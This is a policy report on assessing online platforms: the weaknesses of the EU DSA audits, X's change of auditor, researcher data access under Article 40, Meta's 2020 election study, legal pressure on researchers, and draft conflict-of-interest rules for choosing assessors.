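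An audit covers dozens of duties, and failing one is enough for a negative overall opinion, so auditors need not be strict for more than four in five opinions to be negative. In a simplified example, an audit covers 60 duties and a platform has a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. The chance of a negative opinion is 1 − 0.94⁶⁰, or about 98%. Even if the chance of failing each duty were only 1%, the chance of a negative opinion would be 45%. Readers cannot tell from the overall opinion whether a platform sent some notices late or ignored a serious danger to children, or how carefully the auditor looked.

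The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. These are KPMG's figures for five of them in 2025:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors (Article 28(1)) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
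| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38(1)) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors found far more failures in sending notices than in managing risks. Platforms may be worse at sending notices, but a missing notice is also much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

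The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG describes as steady improvement. Some of the fall probably does reflect improvement, but the percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and the 2025 figures include four services that were new to the audits. Results can also change sharply for reasons that are hard to see from outside. Wikipedia kept the same auditor but went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one bad grade could count several times.

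### How the auditors did the work

Daniel Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* identifies five weaknesses, based on his reading of most of the 2024 reports. Most of his examples come from EY, which audited five of the eight social media platforms.

Holznagel objects most strongly to gaps in the audits. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the protection of minors, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's. EY explained that the Commission was investigating these matters and might hold evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel found no exemption in Article 37 for matters under investigation. EY also confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so it could not blame a lack of access. An outside check would have been especially useful on these duties because the regulator already suspected a problem.

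Auditors were also reluctant to say what the law means. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's penalties start at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the region concerned. Holznagel found no place where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

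He blames the auditors for this more than the rules, arguing that a platform's benchmarks may supply a metric but not determine what the law means. The European Commission's regulation makes that argument harder to defend. Its introductory text says that if a platform complies by its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thought seven violations far too many could therefore still feel obliged to pass Facebook.

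EY's testing was also limited. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY described inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a confirmation was sent. If 5% of confirmations never arrived, one test would have a 5% chance of catching the fault, while 60 tests would have about a 95% chance. Holznagel would like auditors to send large numbers of reports and observe what happens, as evaluators of an earlier German law did.

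Auditors mostly reviewed procedures when they assessed systemic risks. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. As far as Holznagel could tell, EY did not ask whether the scores were right or whether YouTube had missed anything.

His last criticism is that EY stated it gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and that KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. An auditor who takes this position cannot say whether a ranking system encourages compulsive use or shows self-harm content to children who never looked for it.

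Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, found that the first reports paid too little attention to platform design and were vague about data and methods. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how the auditors of eight platforms checked compliance with the rule on labelling influencers' paid posts. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the rule differently and some checked more thoroughly than others.

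The most systematic study, *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026), compared the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all. It examined how auditors assessed users' control over recommendations, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting adverts with sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. Two of the researchers read every report in full. For each platform and rule, the team recorded the methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusion, then looked for patterns across the 12 combinations.

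Auditors checked the same rules in very different ways. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach, and its two reports were nearly identical. KPMG said it could not establish whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes to the recommender system.

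The checks on advertising to minors were no more consistent. EY said it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube separates children from adults, but published no error rate. For Meta, EY accepted the age that users gave when they signed up. Meta had stopped showing adverts to users it identified as minors, but that does not protect a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that KPMG gave a negative conclusion when it admitted limits, while EY gave positive conclusions alongside unsupported claims. If this is typical, an auditor that admits its evidence is weak makes its client look worse than an auditor that doesn't. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from TikTok, though, so it could reflect one firm's habits. The sample also left out X, whose auditor was the most critical. The team saw only the public versions of the reports and could not confirm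 that auditors had done the work they described.

The researchers trace the problem to methods that come from financial auditing. If an approval process in an accounts department works today, it will probably work tomorrow, whereas a recommender system changes constantly as it learns from new data. They propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. This is their own field of research, so they have some interest in promoting it, but they cite a good example from an earlier study. For 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos", although the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's documentation would probably have missed this.

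### X's change of auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did reach conclusions on matters that the Commission was investigating. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how the company managed systemic risks. FTI audited X between March and August 2024. By Albert's account, it was the only auditor that year to give negative conclusions on risk management.

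FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting how far they spread. X had treated the policy as a safeguard without considering that it might also create risks.

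FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), also describes a test that contradicted the company. X had said its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. FTI could also be lenient. It saw too little evidence that X enforced its terms objectively, because accounts with large followings or certain checkmarks seemed to enjoy privileges, but it still graded that duty "positive with comments".

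X replied in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that it had repaired a faulty path to its reporting forms. It declined to change how it enforced its terms, arguing that posts from large accounts spread further and so need priority. According to Albert, X also refused to implement the recommendations on systemic risk because the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI.

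X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors, in many cases, to reach no conclusion on duties that the Commission is already investigating because, it says, the Commission may have relevant evidence. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

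BDO followed this advice in its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). It reached no conclusion on 10 provisions under investigation, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks, and had no negative conclusions on the rest. It still gave X a negative overall opinion, explaining that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the investigations. The investigations into Facebook and Instagram instead led EY to give no overall opinion.

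For 14 more provisions, X reported that no relevant events had occurred in the ten months covered, so BDO examined how X had designed its processes but not whether they worked. One of these provisions requires X to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. An assessor could check X's claim by searching its moderation records for repeat offenders.

BDO also assessed its own independence. Auditors have to audit compliance with Article 37, and BDO concluded that X had met the article's independence conditions by hiring BDO. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to examine whether the previous year's audit, which FTI conducted, met those conditions, but the checks BDO described were on itself.

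The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, three months after BDO finished its report. KPMG links the fine to X's public archive of adverts, which lacked essential data and was difficult to access. BDO had reached no conclusion on the archive.

Albert argues that X switched to an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinions. No published evidence shows why X switched, and EU rules for some other kinds of audit require companies to change auditors periodically. Only two of the 19 services in the first cycle, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. Sixteen of the 19 had received negative overall opinions, so most platforms must have kept auditors who had found fault with them. Auditors do not seem to lose clients over routine criticism, but the one firm that found against a platform on systemic risk did lose its client. Every other auditor will have noticed, although a single case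 proves little.

### The case for commercial auditors

Few organisations other than commercial auditors could do this volume of work on schedule. FTI put ten people on the audit of X, including a machine-learning expert and former regulators, and finished in just over five months. In 2025 auditors completed reports on 23 services. Annual audits let regulators see whether a platform has corrected a fault. For example, negative conclusions on the duty to explain content restrictions to users fell from 26% to 5% between the two cycles.

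Auditors have also had access that other outsiders lacked. KPMG found that no vetted researcher had requested non-public data under the DSA in the period covered by the 2025 audits, because the detailed rules took effect only that October. The auditors were already inspecting internal systems under contracts that protected confidential information. Their reports made some of a platform's private standards public, including Facebook's threshold of seven violations.

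Professional standards impose some discipline on auditors. BDO worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts, and maintained a system of quality control. Such standards require a firm to plan its work and gather enough evidence to support its opinion, but they don't define what counts as a safe ranking system.

The threat of lawsuits is a weaker reason to rely on commercial auditors than it first appears. A firm that can be sued for careless work has a reason to be careful, but BDO accepts responsibility for its report only to X. This disclaimer is meant to prevent users, parents and regulators from holding BDO liable if they rely on a mistaken opinion. If Albert is right about why auditors avoid matters under investigation, fear of liability also makes them say less.

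### Tasks that suit commercial auditors

Commercial auditors are a reasonable choice when a question has a definite answer that another team could reproduce. In the earlier example of a time limit for teenagers, they could do both the compliance check and the verification. They could also check whether notices arrive on time and whether the totals in a transparency report match the underlying records.

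Even for this work, the EU's experience suggests some changes to the contract. The body that commissions the audit should define the vague terms, so that the platform cannot choose the standard it has to meet. It should require tests on the live service, with enough cases to detect a realistic failure rate. It should also publish the results and rule out exemptions for matters under investigation. If an auditor lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion, it can still report what it tested and found.

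Commercial auditors are a poor choice for judging whether the time limit improves sleep, whether a ranking system harms vulnerable children, or whether a platform has overlooked a serious risk. These questions require research skills and judgement about disputed evidence, and an unfavourable answer could threaten the platform's main product. An auditor that the platform can replace next year has a reason to avoid giving that answer. The pressure would ease if a third party assigned the auditor, but an accounting firm would still lack the research skills to study teenagers' sleep.

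## Choosing between universities, non-profits and public bodies

Commercial auditors can check whether a platform switched on a safety feature, but someone else has to find out whether the feature helps anyone. Universities, research non-profits, advocacy non-profits and public agencies can do some of this work. They have less reason than an accounting firm to worry about whether a platform will rehire them, but they still need funding, data and protection from people who dislike their findings.

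### Criteria for the choice

An assessor should have no stake in the result, either in finding harm or in playing it down. For example, a charity that raises money by warning parents about an app has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

The assessor also needs enough technical skill to work with billions of records and to separate a product's effect on teenagers from the effects of everything else in their lives. Few people can do both. A good test is whether the team has already finished a study with similar data.

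Records of what individual children watched are sensitive, so the assessor must be able to keep them secure. University affiliation does not guarantee this. The Facebook data in the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, came from an academic's quiz app.

It is hard to find one organisation that can both report quickly and keep studying a problem for years. Platforms change their products every few weeks, so a report that takes three years may describe a feature that no longer exists. But harm to mental health can build up over years, and an assessor that runs out of money after 18 months will miss it.

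The assessor must be free to publish. The platform can reasonably ask for a short period to check a draft for personal data, but it should have no power to change the conclusions or delay the report further.

### Universities

A large university employs statisticians, child psychologists and computer scientists, and has an ethics committee that already reviews research on children. Its academics expect to publish their work, and a professor with a permanent post can report an unwelcome result without losing their salary.

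That salary rarely covers the cost of a big study, so academics apply for grants from governments, charities and sometimes platforms. Public and charitable money is getting scarcer, according to *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability*, a report from Columbia University and the Hertie School in Berlin (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers addressed the report to funders, so they have some interest in stressing the shortage. If they are right, grants from platforms will become harder to turn down.

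Universities tend to work slowly and move on after one project. Scott and colleagues call the field a "cottage industry" in which each group obtains a dataset for a single project. Nobody is responsible for checking a year later whether the platform fixed the fault. Academics also build their careers on journal articles, and some assessment work won't produce one. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, suggest that investigating a platform with very sensitive data may resemble contract research more than academic research. A body that wants annual results should therefore pay for a report by a fixed date and let the academics write their articles afterwards.

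### Research non-profits

A research non-profit can hire engineers and analysts with no teaching duties and assign them all to one question for three months. A designer can also set up a new non-profit for the purpose and write its independence rules into its founding documents.

A non-profit usually gets its money from foundations, government contracts or companies. Non-profit status means only that the organisation has no owners who receive its surplus. It could still get all its income from platforms, and its director could fear losing that income.

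Research non-profits often fail because they depend on too few funders. If two foundations supply most of the budget and one changes its priorities, the organisation may have to drop a long study halfway through. A small non-profit may also lack the secure computing and in-house lawyers that a university can provide.

### Advocacy non-profits

Advocacy groups campaign to change policy or how companies behave. They are often the first to notice a problem, because parents and users bring complaints to them. They can open a test account and publish what it was shown the same day.

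Donors who share the group's aims provide most of the money, which gives the group a financial stake in alarming findings. This can bias the design of a study even if every screenshot is genuine. A test account that follows only extreme accounts will be shown plenty of extreme posts, which proves that the platform can show them but not that a typical 14-year-old sees them. Sponsorship by a platform can instead give the group a stake in reassuring findings. TikTok officials quoted in US court filings seem to have hoped for this when their company sponsored the National PTA.

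Advocacy groups are therefore better at proposing questions than at giving the final answer. An assessor can follow up a group's findings by repeating its test with a sample of accounts that behave like those of ordinary teenagers.

### Public agencies

A public agency can obtain data without the platform's permission. The DSA lets national regulators and the European Commission demand records and make a platform explain how its algorithms work, and Ofcom has defended similar powers in the High Court. Taxes or fees set by law fund the agency's work, so it does not have to raise money.

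Regulators who demand data under the DSA may use it only to monitor compliance with the law. An open-ended study of teenagers' sleep could fall outside that purpose unless it helped them judge how a platform manages risks to minors.

A regulator also has a stake in the results when it studies the effects of rules it enforces. This doesn't always stop it from publishing unfavourable results, as Ofcom did publish the finding that children were still encountering harmful material about as often as before. But it would be safer to give the evaluation to a separate public body, such as a health institute.

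Politicians can interfere too, because they set budgets and appoint the heads of agencies. Some will want a particular answer, like the attorney general who told danah boyd to find different data.

### How they compare

These ratings describe a typical organisation of each kind. A particular university or charity may be much better or worse.

| | Universities | Research non-profits | Advocacy non-profits | Public agencies |
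|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Public and charitable grants; sometimes platforms | Foundations, contracts; sometimes companies | Donors who share the cause; sometimes sponsors | Taxes or fees set by law |
| Gain from a particular result | Low without platform grants, though striking results help careers | Low if no company or single donor dominates | High, because alarm attracts donations | Low, except when judging its own rules |
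| Technical skill | High and broad | High but often narrow | Uneven | Uneven |
| Secure data handling | Good at large universities | Uneven | Often weak | Good |
| Speed | Slow | Fast | Very fast | Slow if platforms go to court |
| Staying power | The university lasts but projects end | Weak with few funders | Weak with few donors | Strong until political priorities change |
| Freedom to publish | Strong, unless a data agreement limits it | Depends on the data agreement | Strong for evidence it gathers itself | Limited by law and sometimes by politics |

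For most questions about harm, the best arrangement is for a public agency to obtain the data and a university or research non-profit to analyse them. The agency has the legal power to obtain the data, and the analysts, unlike the agency, have no rules of their own to defend.

### Article 40 as an eligibility rule

The European Union has tried to build this arrangement. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a national regulator can order a very large online platform to give non-public data to a vetted researcher. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists what applicants have to show:

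- They are affiliated with a research organisation.
- They are independent from commercial interests.
- They have disclosed who funds the research.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential.
- They need the data for the time requested, and the request is proportionate.
- The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them.
- They will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

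The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law. The organisation's main goal must be scientific research, and it must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results.

Some campaigning groups can qualify. The definition may include civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission, according to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2024) had warned that the draft rules did not make clear what counted as scientific research, and that many groups' contracts with their researchers might not count as a formal relationship. The final rules address the second concern by accepting "any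 other form of legal association" besides employment. Applicants can be based outside the EU.

The independence condition is strict in principle. Coimisiún na Meán states that applicants must be independent of any commercial interest and that declaring one is not enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, is looser in its details. It requires applicants to declare that they have no commercial interests "relevant to the specific project" and to give the source, amount and duration of the project's funding, but it does not require them to disclose earlier grants.

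The rules also do not include a look-back period. In its document, the Irish regulator asks whether past funding from a platform is a problem, but answers only that applicants must demonstrate independence. A professor who received funding from TikTok for another project two years ago cannot tell from this whether to apply.

The regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment decides which researchers qualify, and the platform has no say. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Researchers may apply through the regulator in their own country, but its assessment does not bind the Irish one.

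A platform ordered to release data can ask the regulator to change the order if it does not have the data, or if releasing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. If the platform still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense, but the regulator may decline.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to object and the regulator 15 days to reply. Requesting mediation, choosing a mediator and completing the process can take another 65 working days. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, researchers could wait almost eight months for data, and longer if the platform goes to court.

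Researchers could obtain valuable data. The European Commission's examples include the posts individual users saw, the data behind the recommendations they received and the results of experiments on new features. Platforms are not allowed to restrict researchers' analytical tools or make them delete data unless the regulator has included such a condition. Researchers should therefore be able to keep harmful posts that the platform later removes.

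Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to journal reviewers or to colleagues not included in their application. Anyone who wants to check a finding has to apply separately, which adds another wait.

### Applications so far

The EU opened its application portal on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained any data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

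Regulators had still not approved any requests for researcher access to platform data by mid-September, almost 11 months after the portal opened. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, in notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they even consider approval. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

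Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, applied on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected their application, one of the first to be turned down, because it failed five of the seven conditions.

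One of the five was affiliation, although all three worked full time at universities. They had sent their proof in a language that the Irish regulator does not use officially, and had written too little about their independence from commercial interests. The refusal is therefore evidence only that the regulator wanted more than they had provided, not that they had a conflict of interest.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame because they applied before the regulators had issued guidance. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal case brought by the whole university, with help from its lawyers, data protection staff and security staff. The advice is sensible, but it puts small non-profits at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their independence or skill.

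Under a different part of Article 40, platforms themselves decide who gets public data. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. The two companies may receive different kinds of application, so the gap is not an exact measure of how fairly they decide.

However, some of X's reasons for refusal were unlawful. In its decision against X, the Commission stated that platforms cannot refuse researchers public data merely because the researchers have no institution behind them, and that the law does not require researchers to be in the EU. According to Tech Policy Press, the decision also treated access charges as an unlawful restriction, particularly if researchers have no alternative. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services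 Act* (2026).

### The 2020 election study

Before Europe had these rules, outsiders could get non-public data only if a company agreed. The largest such project was Meta's study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Its 17 outside academics refused payment. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led the group with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that this "was crucial to our independence."

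The project published its first four papers in July 2023. Three reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part. The team changed some people's feeds for three months around the election, left other people's feeds alone, and surveyed both groups about their political views and knowledge.

One experiment replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Another removed posts that friends had reshared. A third reduced the number of posts from people and pages that shared the user's politics. The fourth paper used data on US Facebook users to map which political news liberals and conservatives saw, without changing anyone's feed.

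The experiments considerably changed what people saw. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. But none of the three changes measurably reduced political polarisation, and people who stopped seeing reshared posts ended up knowing less about the news.

Meta and the academics divided control of the project between them:

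| Decision | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Choice of academics | Stroud and Tucker, but only from people who had worked on an earlier Meta project |
| Experimental designs | The academics and Meta staff together, with Meta's approval |
| Raw data on users | Meta |
| Analysis and wording of the papers | The lead academics had the final say |
| The product during the study | Meta |

Meta staff were also co-authors. The company said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and did not answer to it (Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023)).

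Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. He concluded that the team's work was rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for later collaborations, Tech Policy Press reported. Several of the academics agreed with him that Meta had supplied nearly all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

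According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Wagner objected that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. Meta could have done this while keeping its promises. The academics could ask for any data they knew about, but Meta's staff knew much better what data the company had. Meta could also have refused to take part, and another company still can.

The academics also had no control over how Meta presented the results. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the findings added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reported that the academics disagreed with this account.

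### The dispute over the feed algorithm

A more serious problem came to light after publication. Around the time of the election, Meta had introduced its 63 emergency measures against harmful content, and some of them changed the ranking algorithm that the chronological feed study was meant to test. NYU described that study as finding that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the election.

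In a 2024 letter in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and other researchers argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the comparison group, which still had the ranked feed. Readers might therefore conclude that the ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation when only the emergency version did.

Suppose, for example, that 8 in every 100 posts in the ranked feed normally come from untrustworthy sources, against 6 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm is making things worse. Emergency measures then cut the figure in the ranked feed to 4 and leave the chronological feed at 6. An experiment run while the measures are in place will correctly find less misinformation in the ranked feed, but a reader who applies that result to normal conditions will wrongly conclude that the algorithm reduces misinformation.

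The researchers stood by their findings. They had assigned people to the two feeds at random during the same period, so the comparison was fair for the algorithm as it ran then. The critics are right to question what the result means at other times. The letter does not show how the ordinary algorithm would have affected anyone's political views.

Meta may have had good reasons for the emergency measures, and the dispute does not depend on whether it intended to affect the study. A company that controls the product can change the result of an experiment without altering the data or paying anybody. Refusing payment is therefore worthwhile but not enough. The academics also needed the right to be told about changes to the ranking algorithm as they happened, and to extend or repeat the experiment once the emergency measures ended.

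### METR and free access to AI models

Assessors of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. METR, a US research non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, has a stated policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted in-kind support in the form of computing credits and free access to models.

Under this policy, METR takes no fee from AI companies but still depends on them for access. A company can refuse to share a model or stop providing credits, which leaves METR in much the same position as the unpaid academics in the election study.

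A company that shares confidential data may also want to remove parts of a report before publication. A platform could argue that details of its ranking system would help spammers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge whether a cut was necessary without seeing what was removed. An access agreement should let someone other than the company rule on redactions, as Article 40 does when a platform objects that an order would expose trade secrets.

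### Lawsuits and political pressure

Assessors who gather data without a company's permission avoid this dependence but risk being sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that had published reports on hate speech on X. The company accused the group of scraping data in breach of the platform's terms and of driving away advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

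X also sued Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, which had reported that adverts for major brands appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that the group had engineered these pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands, then refreshing its feed until they appeared. The allegation raised a legitimate question about method, which another researcher could have tested at far less expense than a lawsuit by repeating the exercise with ordinary accounts. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024 while fighting this and other legal battles.

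A group can therefore win in court and still lose the money it needed for its next study. Other groups may then decide not to study the company. Scott and colleagues found that relations between platforms and researchers were increasingly antagonistic, and that many platforms were restricting access to public data or threatening legal action over research that they said broke their terms of service.

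Large universities have been vulnerable too. The Stanford Internet Observatory studied election misinformation and the sexual exploitation of children online. Republicans in Congress investigated it over claims that it had helped the government censor conservatives, and conservative activists sued. In 2024 Stanford cut the observatory back sharply and did not renew the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The university denied that it was dismantling the group and said the work on child safety would continue. Even a long-established university may not protect a research team that attracts subpoenas, especially if the team's members lack permanent posts.

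Governments can also apply pressure through funding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) links a wider decline in independent scrutiny to the US government's cuts to research on these subjects and to the platforms' closer alignment with that government. An assessor with funding from several countries or kinds of funder would be harder to silence this way.

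Scott and colleagues propose legal "safe harbours" to protect public-interest researchers from liability, and a shared fund to help pay for their lawyers if they are sued. They estimate that the two together would cost $75,000 to $200,000 over one or two years. That might pay for setting up a fund, but a single contested lawsuit can cost millions of dollars.

A body that appoints its own assessors can offer them more legal protection by promising in the contract to pay for their defense and keeping enough in reserve to do so. If the platform is a party to the agreement, as in a court settlement, the body can also require it to give up the right to sue over work that stays within the agreed rules.

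## Writing the conflict-of-interest rules

Any body that appoints assessors needs written rules on conflicts of interest, whether it chooses accounting firms, universities or charities. The rules must specify which ties count, whose ties count, how large and how recent a tie must be, and what happens to an applicant who has one. Medical research bodies have had to answer the same questions, so a designer can borrow some of their wording.

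### Rules already in force

Under federal regulations published online in the eCFR, researchers funded by the US Public Health Service (PHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health, must tell their university about any "significant financial interest". An interest in a listed company is significant if the researcher's pay from it over the past 12 months and current shareholding total more than $5,000. In an unlisted company, any shareholding counts. The threshold was generally $10,000 before a 2011 revision, according to Policy & Medicine's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011).

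When a researcher's interest crosses the threshold, the university decides whether it could "directly and significantly affect" the research and, if so, writes a plan to manage it. The plan might require the researcher to publish the conflict, sell the shares or leave the project, but disqualification is not automatic.

The National Academies have a stricter conflict-of-interest rule for the committees that write their reports than for the boards that oversee their programmes. Under the Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a board member with a financial conflict must stay out of the decision it affects. The Academies' *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023) explains that they may not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict to a report-writing committee unless they judge the conflict unavoidable and promptly make it public.

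Cochrane limits how many authors of a medical review may have conflicts of interest. *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content* (Macbeth, Webster and colleagues, 2020) requires the first author, the last author and at least two-thirds of the whole team to be free of relevant financial conflicts. A team of six can therefore include two people with conflicts, but a team of two can include none. The previous requirement was more than half the team, according to an earlier Cochrane proposal. Cochrane says the 2020 rules have applied to every new submission since October 2025.

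| | PHS-funded researchers | National Academies oversight boards | Cochrane review authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial threshold | More than $5,000 in pay and shares combined; any shares in an unlisted company | $15,000 for assets; none for income | None |
| Period | Pay in the past 12 months; shares held now | Current ties | From 36 months before the review is registered until publication |
| Consequence | The university reviews the interest and manages any conflict | The member steps aside from the decision | Employees, owners and patent holders cannot be authors; others with conflicts cannot be first or last author |

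Conflict-of-interest rules differ in how they count financial interests and what they require, so comparing the dollar figures alone would be misleading. Suppose a researcher earned $3,000 from a listed company this year as a consultant and owns $2,500 of its shares. Under the PHS rule the total is $5,500, so the researcher must declare it but may well be allowed to continue. On a National Academies board the shares would be too small to matter, but a current consulting contract would require the researcher to step aside. At Cochrane the researcher could not be first or last author.

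### Which interests count

> Clause 1. An interest is any payment, property or help of value that an applicant has, has had or expects from an interested party. Interested parties are the platform under assessment, its competitors, the major owners of either, and anyone bringing or defending a legal claim over platform harms. Interests include salary, shares, consulting and speaking fees, research grants, gifts to a laboratory, fees for expert evidence, travel, computing credits, and special access to data, except access given for this assessment.

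The list is long because researchers disagree about what to declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe researchers who disclosed industry funding but still stated that they had no competing interests. Researchers also varied in whether they declared past funding, collaboration or special access to data. An application form should therefore ask "Has a platform given your laboratory anything?", and the body should decide whether the answer amounts to a conflict.

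Conflict-of-interest rules can easily miss gifts to a laboratory. The PHS definition covers pay for services, shares and income from patents, but it does not clearly cover money that a company gives a university for a professor's team. Cochrane treats such money as a personal payment if the researcher has access to or controls it. Cochrane's test is better because a gift that pays for two junior researchers can help a professor's career as much as a fee would.

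The PHS rule on travel is a useful model for rules on in-kind support. Researchers must declare who paid for a trip, where they went, why and for how long, even if they never learn the cost. The rule exempts trips that governments and universities pay for.

Rules on expert-witness fees need careful wording. Cochrane counts payment for testimony only if it comes from a commercial organisation with a financial interest in the topic. A platform rule with the same wording would cover an expert paid by Meta but not one working for parents or school districts suing Meta. The National Academies' policy covers both, because it applies to expert-witness work for any entity with a financial interest in the decision, even if the witness is unpaid.

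A platform's rivals also stand to gain if an assessor finds that the platform's product harms children. Cochrane deals with a similar problem by counting money from the makers of any treatment that a review might use as a comparison as a conflict of interest.

The National Academies exempt research grants awarded on merit if the funder places no restrictions on the research or its publication. An assessment body should not copy this exemption for platform money, because industrial selection works just as well through grants with no restrictions.

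### Whose interests count

> Clause 2. Applicants must declare their own interests and those of their spouse or partner, dependent children and employer. An employer's interest counts if the applicant controls the money, or if one interested party supplies more than 10% of the employer's income. Everyone who helps choose assessors must make the same declaration.

The PHS rule covers spouses and dependent children, and the National Academies' policy adds domestic partners. Without such a clause, an applicant could pass the test by putting shares in a spouse's name.

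Rules about employers are harder to write because most large universities receive some funding from a technology company. If a university with an income of $2 billion takes $5 million from Google, that is 0.25% of its income, and a psychologist there may never have heard of the grant. A non-profit that gets 40% of its $5 million income from one donor is very different, because all its staff could lose their jobs if the donor left. The 10% limit is a judgement, and a designer could reasonably choose another figure, but the rules need to set one.

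The clause covers the people who choose assessors because they can have conflicts too. POGO (2021), a US watchdog, complained that members of a National Academies committee had ties to drug companies. It also pointed to Kaiser Health News reporting that the Academies themselves had received millions of dollars from such companies.

### Thresholds

> Clause 3. Applicants must declare every interest, whatever its value. Shares worth $5,000 or less in total, and holdings in diversified funds, do not restrict an applicant's role.

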